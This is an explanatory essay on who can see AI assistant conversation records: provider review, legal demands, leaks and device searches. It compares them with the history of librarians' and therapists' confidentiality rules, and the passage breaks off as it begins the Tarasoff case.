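# Librarians' and Clinicians' Confidentiality Rules and the Records of AI Assistant Conversations

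## Who can see a conversation with an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them for help with homework and spreadsheets, and also to discuss their illnesses and marriages. The company that runs an assistant, its provider, normally stores these conversations. The conversation record consists of the stored text, any files the user uploaded and the user's account details.

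Librarians and therapists hold much the same kind of material. A librarian can know what a person has read, and a therapist can know what a person has confided. In the United States, statutes, professional codes and court decisions restrict what both may do with that knowledge. AI providers work largely under privacy policies that they write and can revise. People disagree about whether the older professional duties should bind these providers, and much of the disagreement depends on practical details, such as who inside the company reads conversations and what the police need to get them.

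### The path of one message

Suppose a woman uses her phone to tell ChatGPT that she has started drinking again and that her husband does not know. The app sends her words to a data center, where the model processes them and returns an answer, and the exchange appears in her chat history when she next logs in, according to The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*.

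Encryption protects a conversation from some outsiders, but not from the provider. Anthropic, for example, encrypts conversations in transit and in storage, which helps against an eavesdropper on the network or a thief with a stolen disk. The messaging app Signal encrypts texts so that Signal itself cannot read them, but as The Washington Post points out, OpenAI and Anthropic have to see a question to answer it.

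The server receives more than her words. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the user's name, date of birth and payment details, the device's type and internet address, the time of each request and a rough location. Lawyers divide such a record into content, which is what was said (here, the sentence about drinking and ChatGPT's reply), and non-content data, which is everything else, such as her name, email address, payments and login times. Non-content data links an otherwise anonymous confession to a person, though it can look harmless.

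Automated systems check the conversation next. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes running user content through classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognize known harmful files. A confession about drinking would probably not be flagged. If she had written that she meant to hurt her husband, the software might have flagged the conversation, and a trained employee or contractor would then have reviewed it, along with the surrounding messages and any pattern in her behavior over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case for deeper investigation.

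Human review, in which a provider's staff or contractors read conversations, is done for safety and other reasons. OpenAI allows it for four purposes: investigating abuse or a security incident, helping a user who has asked for support or fixing a fault in the product, handling legal matters, and improving the model unless the user has opted out. Anthropic's employees by default see a Claude conversation only if the user shares it as feedback or if enforcing the company's usage rules requires it. If users let Anthropic improve Claude with their chats, a small number of people who work on training also have access, after software has separated each chat from the user's ID, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to reviewers, some of them at outside firms, and disconnects the chats from the account before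 those firms receive them, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

A de-identified record has no name on it, but other details can still reveal who the person is. If the woman had mentioned her husband's job and their town, a reviewer from the same town might well recognize her. OpenAI and Google both advise users not to enter anything sensitive or confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see, while a therapist tells a new patient roughly the opposite.

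Depending on her settings, her words may also be used to train later models, and the copy used for training may no longer be linked to her account. When she deletes the conversation, it disappears from her history at once, and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives a period of up to 30 days for removing it from the company's systems. But deletion does not remove copies that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from her account, and the company keeps others longer for security or legal reasons. A file that she saved separately from the chat remains until she deletes that too. At Google, a chat that a human reviewer has read is kept for up to three years after the user deletes it.

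Outsiders can also delay deletion. If the police make a valid request, OpenAI (2026) will preserve a user's data for 90 days while they seek the legal authority to obtain it, and for another 90 if they ask again. A court can suspend deletion for far more people at once, as one did in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. The provider may therefore hold much more than the user can still see in her chat history.

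### How the record reaches other people

A conversation record can leave the server through the company's own use of it, a legal demand, a voluntary report or a leak.

OpenAI uses conversations for review and training. It also discloses personal data to firms that supply it with hosting, customer service and safety support, to its affiliates, and to the other side in a merger or bankruptcy. If the woman had typed her message into an account that her employer manages, the employer's administrators could read it. OpenAI says it does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers, though it personalizes the ads it shows to users on its free and cheapest plans, subject to their settings.

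A legal demand is a demand, enforceable by a court, that the provider produce the record. OpenAI reports that in the second half of 2025 it received 224 government demands for non-content data and disclosed data in 146 of those cases. It received 75 demands for content and disclosed data in 62. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for non-content data, nearly three times as many as in the previous six months, and 146 for content, nearly twice as many. Anthropic received far fewer in the second half of 2025, with 20 for non-content data and two for content. All these figures exclude demands from private parties in lawsuits and searches of users' own phones.

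A provider can report a conversation on its own initiative. OpenAI says in its safety statement that it notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. According to The Washington Post, Anthropic will disclose limited information if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent serious harm. OpenAI's formal terms are looser, allowing it to share personal data with authorities, "industry peers" or other third parties if it determines, "in our sole discretion", that a user has broken its terms. A provider can also choose not to report. OpenAI had banned the account of the suspect in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, without alerting the Canadian police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized.

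Two kinds of disclosure fall between voluntary and compelled. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, police may ask for data without court papers, and the provider decides whether to agree. OpenAI received ten such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. A federal statute requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they find, and these reports are far more numerous. OpenAI sent 126,597 in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for them.

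Conversations can leak without anyone deciding to disclose them, and several of the worst leaks have happened at smaller companies that relay messages between users and models. Chat & Ask AI is an app that passes questions on to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and keeps its own copy of the exchange. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that the app's carelessly configured database let an outside researcher access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, including requests for help with suicide notes. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI service 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats.

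An intermediary can also pass a message to a company the user has never heard of. OpenRouter forwards requests to more than 80 businesses that host AI models, and it offers a setting under which none of them may keep or reuse the data. *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) describes how the security firm Dragos tested such promises by planting unique passwords and prompts in its requests. Somebody used them, in some cases almost immediately, and Dragos confirmed leaks at several hosts, which OpenRouter then removed. Rašić concludes that users must choose and vouch for the host themselves, which is a lot to expect of someone writing to an assistant about a private matter such as her drinking.

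The large providers have had a different kind of exposure. At least 200 conversations that people had shared from Claude appeared in Google searches in July 2026, some containing résumés and health details, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up*. The conversations were exposed through the sharing feature, without a break-in to Anthropic's servers.

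### The copy on the user's own phone

The police, or an opponent in a lawsuit, need none of these four routes if they can get at the user's device. The Washington Post found a dozen court cases over two years in which the public record cited chatbot transcripts, and in many of them the transcript came from a search of the user's phone or computer. A Missouri man let an officer look through his phone without a warrant. A Michigan defense lawyer offered his client's devices for a search to show that the man had nothing to hide. A suspect in a vandalism case gave police his passcode, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) mentions the vandalism case.

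A dozen cases from public records and local news are surely an undercount, and they should not be used to infer proportions. They are still a useful reminder that a provider's policy on government requests, however strict, does not affect a search that the provider never learns about.

### What the legal demands are

Suppose the woman's marriage ends and her husband seeks custody of their children. His lawyer wants to see what she told ChatGPT, and would ordinarily request it from her through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand relevant material to the other. She would have to search her chat history and produce what the rules require.

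The lawyer could also subpoena the provider. A subpoena is a legal demand for records or testimony that usually doesn't require a judge to find probable cause, and in a civil case a lawyer can often issue one. OpenAI (2026) warns such lawyers that it may object to producing anything about their opponent until they have exhausted efforts to get it from that opponent through discovery.

Police and prosecutors use subpoenas too, but they can also seek court orders and warrants, which are stronger. A court order is a judge's command, and how much the police must show to get one depends on the statute behind it. A warrant is a judge's authorization to search. It must rest on probable cause, meaning facts that give good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and it must name what the police may search. American authorities can obtain non-content data from OpenAI with a subpoena or a court order,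 but the company requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. These requirements largely follow the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 statute that governs when online services may or must disclose what they store. OpenAI also commits to telling the user before it gives any data to a government, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency where a warning could put someone in danger.

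### Three protections that bind different people

The words "confidential" and "private", which people often apply to conversations, cover at least three separate protections. Each restrains a different party, so neither word is enough to establish who may see a conversation.

A duty of confidentiality binds whoever holds the information. A therapist who tells a patient's employer about her drinking has broken it, even if no court or police officer was involved. Privilege is a rule of evidence that limits what a court can compel. If the patient's husband has his lawyer call the therapist as a witness, she may be able to keep her sessions out of the case. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and seizures by the government, so police ordinarily need a warrant to look through her phone. It does not apply to her husband if he looks through the phone on his own.

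Confidentiality, privilege and Fourth Amendment protection are separate, and a record can have one without the others. Many state statutes require libraries to keep borrowers' records confidential but allow a court to order their disclosure, so the borrower has confidentiality without a privilege. Bank customers expect discretion from their bank, but the Supreme Court held in 1976 that they had no reasonable expectation of privacy under the Fourth Amendment in the bank's records about them. Police who search a lawyer's office under a valid warrant have satisfied the Fourth Amendment, but the client's letters they find there can still be privileged.

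Confidentiality duties, privilege and the Fourth Amendment each offer uncertain or thin protection to someone who confides in an AI assistant. OpenAI places its contractors under confidentiality obligations, but these are presumably owed to OpenAI, so the user has to rely on the company's own policy, which has exceptions. On privilege, *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) describes the case of Bradley Heppner, who was facing securities fraud charges and had drafted notes for his defense with Claude. In February 2026, a federal court in New York declined to shield the notes from the prosecution. As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no federal decision on whether users keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories under the Fourth Amendment. Even a ruling wholly in the users' favor would restrain only the government, so the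 provider could still read conversations, train on them and report them.

### Why most of the law is American

The main providers are American companies, and their contracts apply American law to many users in other countries. According to OpenAI's policy on government requests, most people who use ChatGPT, wherever they live, receive it from a US company operating under US law. Police in Japan or Brazil who want a conversation may therefore have to ask the American authorities, under a treaty, to obtain it through US legal process, although OpenAI will sometimes answer a foreign demand directly if US law permits.

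The European Economic Area and Switzerland are the main exception. Users there deal with Irish subsidiaries of OpenAI and Google, and European data protection law gives them rights over their data, such as the right to object to its use, regardless of the holder's profession. OpenAI tells users in the United States only that they "may have" statutory rights of this kind, depending on where they live. Except in emergencies, OpenAI's Irish company also requires Irish authorities to have an order authorized by a judge before it discloses any user data, whereas an American investigator can get a user's name and login times with a subpoena that no judge has approved.

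## How librarians came to protect reading records, 1938 to 2011

Librarians recognized a duty of confidentiality much later than doctors and lawyers did. In June 1906, New York police arrested Henry Melnek, a nineteen-year-old immigrant, for stealing two books from the Astor Library. Agents of the Russian czar had been watching the city's libraries for people who asked for anarchist literature, and they had followed him home. The librarian told the court that Melnek usually asked for books on anarchy and socialism. Witt (2017), in *The Evolution of Privacy within the American Library Association, 1906–2002*, found no protest from the profession. One newspaper complained that libraries offered such books at all.

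### The 1939 code of ethics

Some librarians soon disagreed. Arthur Bostwick, a former president of the American Library Association (ALA), wrote in 1911 that a library should not reveal a reader's whereabouts against the reader's wishes unless a court ordered it to. He thought such disclosures were unjust and bad for the library, because readers would stay away.

The association did not adopt a confidentiality rule until 1939. During the Depression it wanted to raise librarians' status and protect their jobs, and a stricter code of ethics, closer to those of medicine and law, seemed likely to help. A draft from spring 1938 included a promise of confidentiality. The version sent to the association's Council that November omitted it and told librarians to protect the library's property instead. By February 1939 the drafting committee had restored the promise as an obligation "to treat as confidential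 any private information obtained through contact with library patrons".

Witt thinks this plain wording gave librarians something to cite in later disputes. He also counted articles touching on privacy in the association's publications, and found an average of four a year up to 1938 and seventeen a year from 1939 to 2002. The increase fits his argument but doesn't prove it, because the arrival of computers and the government's growing interest in what people read could also explain the increase.

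### Treasury agents and the FBI

In 1970, US Treasury agents without a subpoena or court order asked public libraries in Atlanta and Milwaukee to identify people who had borrowed material on explosives. The ALA's board accused the government of turning loan records into "suspect lists", according to College & Research Libraries News' *ALA Executive Board Warns Against Access to Circulation Lists*. Treasury Secretary David Kennedy told Congress there had been only three or four isolated investigations, according to Literary Hub's *The Spy Who Shushed Me*. He also barred the agents from making general searches of library records, in a directive that Today in Civil Liberties History's *ATF Agents No Longer Allowed to Snoop on Libraries* dates to July 20.

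The American Library Association then turned its board's advice into policy. Under its *Policy on Confidentiality of Library Records* (1971), every library should declare its loan records confidential and refuse them to any government agency that lacks a subpoena, court order or similar legal process. If an agency produces one, the library should resist until the agency has shown a court good cause. In practice, the library's lawyer checks whether the demand is in proper form and rests on good cause, and insists that the agency correct any defect. The policy therefore protects records from informal requests, but not from a valid legal demand.

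Since the 1960s, FBI agents had been visiting scientific and technical libraries and asking staff to look out for Soviet spies, under what the bureau called the Library Awareness Program. In June 1987 an agent asked librarians at Columbia University to be alert to readers "hostile to the United States". Columbia told the American Library Association, which went to the press, and The New York Times put the story on its front page that September, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *New York Times Exposes FBI Library Awareness Program*.

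The FBI defended the program before Congress the following summer. James Geer, who ran its intelligence division, said the aim was to make librarians sensitive to unusual events, such as an agricultural attaché asking about pulse power, a form of energy used in radar. College & Research Libraries News' *Washington Hotline* contrasts this with librarians' testimony that agents had asked in general terms about readers with "foreign sounding names". The two sides also disagreed about the program's scale. The FBI said it operated in the New York area, but a witness for research libraries said eighteen libraries had reported being approached, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Internal files later showed contacts with at least 21 libraries. They also showed that after the program was exposed, the FBI had run checks on 266 people to see whether Soviet intelligence was behind the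 criticism, as Los Angeles Times' *FBI Checked on Critics of Its Library Probes* reported.

By the time of the hearings, 38 states and the District of Columbia had statutes protecting library records. Nineteen years later, 48 states had them, according to *Testimony of George Christian* (Christian, 2007), a Connecticut library director's statement to the Senate. Library employees who turned an agent away could now cite a law, which was firmer support than a professional code.

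### New York's statute, clause by clause

New York's version, section 4509 of its Civil Practice Law and Rules, is a single sentence, reproduced in full in the New York State Courts' *Library records (CPLR 4509)*. It covers "library records" that contain names or other details identifying a user, so it doesn't cover a count of how often a novel was borrowed last year. The law protected only loan records when the legislature passed it in 1982. In 1988 the legislature added a list that includes database searches, interlibrary loans, photocopy requests and "reference queries", meaning the questions people ask a librarian. Reference queries are the item in the statute most like a conversation with an AI assistant.

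The law protects the records of public, school, college and university libraries, "free association" libraries (private bodies that serve the public), and library systems. It does not list bookstores or companies whose business is answering questions.

Such records "shall be confidential and shall not be disclosed", with a few exceptions. A library may disclose what its own proper operation requires, for example to recover an overdue book. It must disclose records if the user asks or consents, or if a subpoena, court order or other statute requires it. On its face the subpoena exception is wide, since many subpoenas don't need a judge's approval.

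A New York trial court nonetheless gave the statute some force in 1997. FindLaw's text of *Quad/Graphics, Inc. v. Southern Adirondack Library System* describes a printing company whose employees had used its computers to dial into a library's free internet service. The company put its losses at more than $23,000 in telephone charges and 1,770 hours of work. It had nine library identification numbers and wanted the names behind them so it could sue. The judge accepted that the statute creates no absolute privilege and that a court may order disclosure, but he refused to order it. He reasoned that if an employer could have the names, a parent could ask what a child was reading, and spouses could ask about each other.

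The company had also argued that it was the "user" because it owned the computers and the telephone lines. The judge called this specious, since the users were the people at the keyboards. An employer that manages its staff's ChatGPT accounts may be able to see their conversations without a court order.

### When an officer comes to the desk

Police and FBI visits to libraries became more frequent after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the American Library Association wrote its *Guidelines for the Library and its Staff* in response. Individual libraries have their own versions. Under Cornell College's *Confidentiality of Library Records*, whoever is at the desk asks the officer for identification and fetches the head librarian, so a student working the evening shift doesn't have to decide how to respond. The head librarian then meets the officer with a lawyer or a colleague present.

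The librarian's response depends on what legal document, if any, the officer has brought. If there is none, the librarian explains the library's policy and the state's law, and the officer leaves without the records. A librarian described one such request on the website of the American Booksellers Association. A reader had found a hostile note in the margin of a library book and sent the book to the FBI, which asked the library who had borrowed it. The library's lawyer searched for the words on Google and found that they nearly matched a statement by Osama bin Laden in a 1998 interview. The library declined to give names. A week later the FBI served a subpoena for a list of everyone who had borrowed the book since November 2001.

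A library that receives a subpoena has time for its lawyer to examine it for defects and ask a court to cancel or narrow it before the library hands over anything. Officers with a warrant, however, may start searching as soon as they have served it. The library can ask them to wait for its lawyer, though they need not agree, and can try to make sure they look only at what the warrant names.

### Two courts and two answers

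A library that resists a demand for its records may still lose. In 1979 an Iowa state agent investigating cattle mutilations asked the Des Moines Public Library for its loan records, and the staff refused. The county attorney then obtained a subpoena for the names of everyone who had borrowed any book on a long list, mostly about witchcraft. Steven Brown, a cardholder, and the library's board sued to stop the subpoena.

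Opponents of a prosecutor's subpoena for library records lost on every point in the Iowa Supreme Court's *Brown v. Johnston* (1983). Iowa had a statute keeping library records confidential, but it was part of the state's open-records law, and the judges took it to limit only what an ordinary citizen could demand to see, not what a prosecutor could subpoena. The statute also made an exception for disclosure ordered by a court, and a court had to approve this kind of subpoena. The judges were willing to assume that readers had some constitutional privilege, but found that society's need for the names outweighed it. They reasoned that the need was no weaker because the investigation had no suspect, since the names were sought to narrow the search.

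That last step is hard to accept because it implies that the less the police know, the stronger their claim to everybody's records. The judges had also said that courts should ask whether the information was available elsewhere, but they did not ask this about the cattle investigation.

Iowa's legislators were evidently also dissatisfied, and in 1984 they passed *Senate File 442* (1983), which limits police access to library records to investigations of a particular person or organization suspected of a known crime. A judge must also find the need for the information "cogent and compelling". The agent's list of witchcraft books would not have met the first condition.

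The Colorado Supreme Court reached a very different result in *Tattered Cover, Inc. v. City of Thornton* (2002). Police had found a methamphetamine laboratory in the main bedroom of a trailer, near two new-looking books on how to make such drugs. In the trash, they found a mailing envelope from the Tattered Cover, a Denver bookstore, addressed to one of the suspects. The envelope had an invoice number but no titles, and the police wanted the store to tell them what had been in it.

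The store's owner, Joyce Meskis, refused a first demand, an administrative subpoena with no legal force. Several prosecutors in one county would not approve a search warrant, so the lead officer got one through another county without telling them. When six officers arrived at the store, Meskis called her lawyer, who called the district attorney's office. A prosecutor there persuaded the police to wait for a court ruling.

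The Colorado judges recognized a right to buy books anonymously. They relied on the state constitution because the US Supreme Court had suggested in 1978 that federal law requires little more than a properly specific warrant, even for a police search of a newspaper's offices. The procedure they set out is roughly as follows.

- A bookstore that is not itself under suspicion gets a hearing before any search for its customers' purchase records.
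- At the hearing the police must show a compelling need for the specific record. A general need to solve crimes does not count, since it would almost always be compelling.
- In judging that need, the court may consider whether the police have reasonable alternatives and whether the warrant is too broad.
- The court weighs the need against the harm that the search would do to people's willingness to buy and read books. The harm is usually smaller if the police do not care what the book is about.

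The judges illustrated the last point with the example of a baseball book, bearing a store's price sticker, found near a drug laboratory. Police seeking the buyer's name would be trying to place a person at the scene, and they might well be allowed to see the purchase record. The Thornton police, by contrast, wanted the suspect's purchase record largely because of the books' contents.

They gave three reasons for needing the invoice. First, it would help prove that the suspect ran the laboratory knowingly, but a working laboratory was already good evidence that whoever ran it did so knowingly. Second, it would help show that he occupied that bedroom, but the police had apparently never followed up the fingerprints on the glassware or interviewed the neighbors. Third, it would "connect" him to the crime, which meant inferring his actions from his reading. The court ruled for the bookstore.

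The Iowa investigators won even though they demanded the names of every reader of a whole shelf of books, while the Colorado police lost even though they sought only one invoice for one suspect. The outcomes differed partly because the courts applied different constitutions and partly because of the evidence. Meskis testified that she had received more than a hundred supportive letters from customers, and the city offered nothing to contradict her claim that the search would frighten people away from controversial books. However, a store's loyal customers are not a fair sample of readers, and their letters show what people feel rather than what they do.

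### Deleting the link between reader and book

All these protections depend on a library being able to go to court and its readers eventually being able to hear about it. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, undermined both conditions. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records, including a library's, with an order from a court that meets in secret, and it forbade the library to tell anyone. The power lapsed in March 2020. PBS's *Libraries and Liberties* reported that Anne Turner, the library director in Santa Cruz, California, put up notices warning readers that the library could no longer guarantee their privacy.

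Santa Cruz also began to shred its discarded paperwork every day instead of about once a week. "The basic strategy now is to keep as little historical information as possible," Turner said (Murphy, 2003, *Librarians Use Shredder to Show Opposition to New FBI Powers*). Thousands of other libraries were destroying records too. The Justice Department agreed that this was legal unless the FBI had already subpoenaed the records.

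Libraries could do the same in software. While a book is out, the system links it to the borrower's card so that the library knows who has it. Once the book is returned, the library has little need for the link. Santa Cruz Public Libraries delete it on return unless the reader owes money, but still track how many items were borrowed. The San Francisco Public Library's *Confidentiality and the USA PATRIOT ACT* describes a similar rule for books returned on time. San Francisco also programs its public computers to erase each user's searches at the end of the session, and regularly deletes the names attached to reference questions. Palo Alto deleted the link six days after a return, according to CBS News' *Rebel Librarians Go On A Tear*. An FBI spokesman said in the same piece that the agency would get by without the records.

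Deletion works against every kind of demand, including secret ones, and does not depend on a librarian's courage or a judge's sympathy. This matters because librarians responded differently to police requests for information about readers. In a survey sent to 1,500 libraries in the fall of 2002, which Murphy reports, staff at 219 said they had cooperated with such requests and staff at 225 said they had not, though some of the 219 may have been obeying valid court orders. Deletion also prevents libraries from helping readers who want the title of a book they borrowed months ago, or detectives with an excellent reason to ask. It does not remove records of current loans or the register of cardholders.

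A case in Connecticut showed that keeping few records could also turn a narrow request into a very broad one. On July 13, 2005, two FBI agents served a national security letter on George Christian, who ran Library Connection, a consortium that managed computer systems for 27 libraries. A national security letter is a demand for records that the FBI issues without a judge's approval, and at the time it came with a permanent gag order. The FBI wanted the subscriber information of anyone connected with one internet address during a 45-minute period on February 15. The address belonged to a router at one of the libraries. Without a log, nobody could tell which computer behind the router had been used, or by whom, so Christian and his colleagues took the letter to cover everything they held about all of that library's patrons.

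Christian and three colleagues sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Because of the gag order, they had to watch their own hearing on closed-circuit television from a locked room. John Ashcroft, as attorney general, had called librarians "hysterical" and denied that the government had used the PATRIOT Act in libraries. Congress was now debating whether to renew the act, and the four could not tell lawmakers about their letter. A federal judge found no compelling reason for the gag order, but the government appealed, and the librarians could not speak publicly until May 2006. A month later the FBI dropped its demand, according to the ACLU's *Government Drops Demand for Library Records*.

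The government had a reason to seek the records, because someone had transmitted a terrorist threat during those 45 minutes, according to AviationPros' *Librarian who Fended Off FBI Warns Against Government Secrecy in Terrorism Investigations*. But Christian had noticed that the FBI dated its letter in May and delivered it in July, which suggested little urgency. He said the librarians only wanted a judge to review the request. Because the FBI gave up, the case did not settle whether it had been entitled to the records.

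### California extends the rule to booksellers

Library statutes did not protect people who bought their books, and by 2011 online stores and e-readers were producing far more detailed records than paper invoices. California's *Reader Privacy Act* (2011), in force since January 2012, gave customers of commercial book services protections similar to those for library users, and in some respects stricter.

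Before the police can get a reader's records, a judge must find that there is probable cause, that the police have a compelling interest in the records and that there is no less intrusive way to get the information. The company must have notice in time to contest the order, and the police must normally notify the reader when they carry it out, although a judge can allow a delay of up to 90 days. A private party in a lawsuit must also show a compelling interest and that there is no less intrusive way to get the information, and the reader has at least 35 days to object before the company discloses the records. Much of this resembles the test in the Tattered Cover case. There are exceptions for emergencies that threaten life and for crimes against the company or the reader. A company that knowingly breaks the rule by giving records to a government agency can owe the reader up to $500 per violation,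 and up to another $500 per violation in a case brought by public prosecutors.

Whether the act could apply to an AI assistant depends on its definitions. It binds companies that offer a "book service", meaning a service whose "primary purpose" is the rental, purchase, borrowing, browsing or viewing of books. It defines a book as "paginated or similarly organized content" of the kind normally published in a volume. The wording appears not to have changed since the act passed, judging by LegalFina's *Section § 1798.90*, a copy of the code from June 2026.

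The act does not cover ChatGPT conversations. A conversation has no pages and is not published in a volume, and although people ask assistants to summarize novels or explain a chapter they have uploaded, this is one use among many. The act would protect the record if the woman who told ChatGPT about her drinking had bought an e-book about alcoholism instead, but it does not protect her conversation, which is surely more private. Police who wanted the conversation would seek it under the Stored Communications Act.

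The case is stronger for some assistants, such as one that an e-book store builds into its reading app so that customers can ask about the chapter on the screen. The store is plainly a book service, and "personal information" includes anything that relates to a customer's use of the service or of a book, so the act ought to cover those questions and answers. A lawyer could make a more ambitious argument about Google, which is a provider under the act because it sells e-books. The act also defines personal information as any information that relates to a user of the book service, which, read literally, could include an e-book customer's Gemini chats. But it would also include her email, and a court would probably conclude that the legislators did not intend a law about readers to go so far.

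Even where the act applies, it protects records much less than a librarian's duty does. It controls what a company may give to state and local agencies and what courts may force it to give to anyone. It does not stop the company from reading the records or voluntarily sharing them with another business. Applied unchanged to an AI provider, it would not restrict human review of conversations or training on them.

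### Does being watched change what people read?

Librarians and the Colorado judges relied on the idea that people read less freely when they think someone may be watching. The legal scholar Neil Richards developed this idea into a general theory in his 2008 article *Intellectual Privacy*. He argued that free speech is of little use to people who have had no chance to work out what they think, which they do by reading, thinking in private and discussing ideas with people they trust. Surveillance at this stage pushes them toward safe, conventional ideas, and the loss is hard to see because nobody can identify the books that people decided not to read. Richards concluded that the law should protect reading and private thought as part of free expression, and that companies holding records of them, such as search engines, should owe duties of confidentiality like those librarians had developed.

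In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively the agency collected internet data. This was something close to an experiment for testing part of Richards's argument. If Richards was right, people should then have grown warier of sensitive subjects.

Jonathon Penney looked for this on Wikipedia in a study published in 2016. He chose 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects with the help of a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and followed their monthly page views from the start of 2012 to August 2014. He used an interrupted time series, a method that fits one trend to the months before an event and another to the months after it, and tests for a break between them. Penney found that views had been rising before June 2013, then dropped suddenly, by nearly 30 percent by one measure,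 and declined afterward. The sets of articles he used for comparison did not show the same pattern.

In a 2015 version of their paper, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. They had asked people to rate how sensitive each term was, including how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government. After the revelations, searches fell for the terms that seemed likely to cause such trouble. The fall in the United States was a few percent and mostly confined to these terms, while in other countries searches for personally sensitive terms fell as well.

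Both results are in the direction Richards would expect, but neither is conclusive. Everyone learned of the surveillance at the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had led people to look up terrorism, so some decline by the summer was likely anyway. Penney's page counts left out mobile readers when many people were moving to phones, although this should have affected his comparison articles too. Google publishes a relative index of searches rather than their number, which makes a small change hard to interpret. Some chilling probably did occur, but one estimate is several times the other, so neither figure is reliable.

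The studies measure how people react to news of surveillance, and better data would not change the fact that surveillance has no chilling effect on people who never hear about it. If chilling were the only harm, the Connecticut gag order would have helped readers by keeping the surveillance secret. In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), Richards argued that secret surveillance also gives the watcher power over the watched, for instance to blackmail them or treat them worse than others. This argument applies even to readers who never change their habits.

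### Librarians and AI tools

The American Library Association's code of ethics now promises confidentiality for "information sought or received" as well as for what people borrow, and a question typed into an AI tool on a library's website fits that description. In June 2026 the association's Council approved the *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries*, which builds on existing policies (American Libraries, *Council II*, 2026). Under the guidance, libraries should review a product first and adopt it only if they can document a clear benefit and adequate safeguards. If the vendor's controls cannot adequately reduce the privacy risks, a library may delay, refuse or remove the product, which the guidance describes as "an affirmative professional choice" rather than a failure to keep up.

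The older statutes may not do much to protect AI chats. The EveryLibrary Institute (2026) published an analysis by members of a Georgetown University law clinic of how state library privacy laws apply to AI tools and to outside companies' data practices. New York's section 4509 shows why such an analysis is needed, because its single sentence protects library records but does not settle whether a chat stored on a vendor's server is the library's record or the vendor's. A librarian can try to settle this by contract or decline to buy the tool, but neither step affects what a reader types into the vendor's public app at home.

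## How therapists' confidentiality gained a privilege and a duty to warn, 1970 to 2023

A doctor's promise of secrecy is far older than a librarian's, but it has long had exceptions. Under the American Medical Association's 1957 principles, a doctor could reveal a patient's confidences if the law required it or if it was necessary for the welfare of the patient or the community. The promise also bound only the doctor and gave patients no way to stop their doctor from testifying in court.

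They needed a privilege for that, and legislators were slow to write one for therapy. Until about 1950, no American statute dealt specifically with what people told a psychotherapist, according to the history in the Supreme Court of California's *In re Lifschutz* (1970). Psychiatrists could often rely on the general doctor-patient privilege, but psychologists, who used many of the same techniques, often could not. Psychologists' organizations then lobbied so successfully that in several states their patients had more protection than psychiatrists' patients. California ended this difference in 1965 by giving both groups the same privilege.

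### A psychiatrist in contempt

The California privilege had an exception for patients who sue over their own mental state. In 1968 Joseph Housek sued John Arabian over an alleged assault and claimed, among other things, "severe mental and emotional distress". Under questioning he mentioned that he had seen a psychiatrist, Joseph Lifschutz, for six months about ten years earlier. Arabian subpoenaed Lifschutz and his records. Lifschutz appeared but refused to say even whether Housek had been his patient.

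A judge ordered Lifschutz to answer. He took the order to the US Supreme Court with the support of the American Psychiatric Association and two other professional bodies, but the justices declined to hear him (*Lifschutz v. Superior Court of California, County of San Mateo*, 1969). That December the judge jailed him for contempt.

Lifschutz argued that the Constitution gave therapists a right to absolute confidentiality, whatever the patient wanted. The Supreme Court of California unanimously rejected this, reasoning that the privacy at stake was the patient's and that an absolute privilege would stop patients from waiving it without their therapist's consent. The court also noted that psychotherapy had flourished although no state had a privilege as broad as the one Lifschutz said it needed. It considered the possibility that patients did not know the law, but called this speculation.

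The court gave patients more protection than it gave Lifschutz. It found that the confidentiality of therapy had roots in the constitutional right to privacy, and it read the exception narrowly. A patient who sues gives up confidentiality only for what is directly relevant to the mental condition in the claim. The judges doubted that decade-old therapy would be relevant to the ordinary distress that follows an assault. The patient has the initial burden of showing that the material is unrelated, since no one else on either side knows what the sessions were about. A judge can then restrict the questions or seal the answers. But nobody had yet argued that Housek's records were irrelevant, so the finding of contempt stood.

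Federal judges later disagreed about whether a patient who claims emotional distress waives the privilege. Some treat any such claim as a waiver. Others find a waiver only if the patient relies on what was said in therapy, and many exempt "garden variety" distress, the kind anyone might feel after the event. According to the legal treatise chapter *Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, patients can also lose the privilege by testifying about their sessions, telling a third party what was said, or failing to object when the therapist takes the stand.

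### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

On August 20, 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. Poddar was a voluntary outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley. He did not name the woman, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff.

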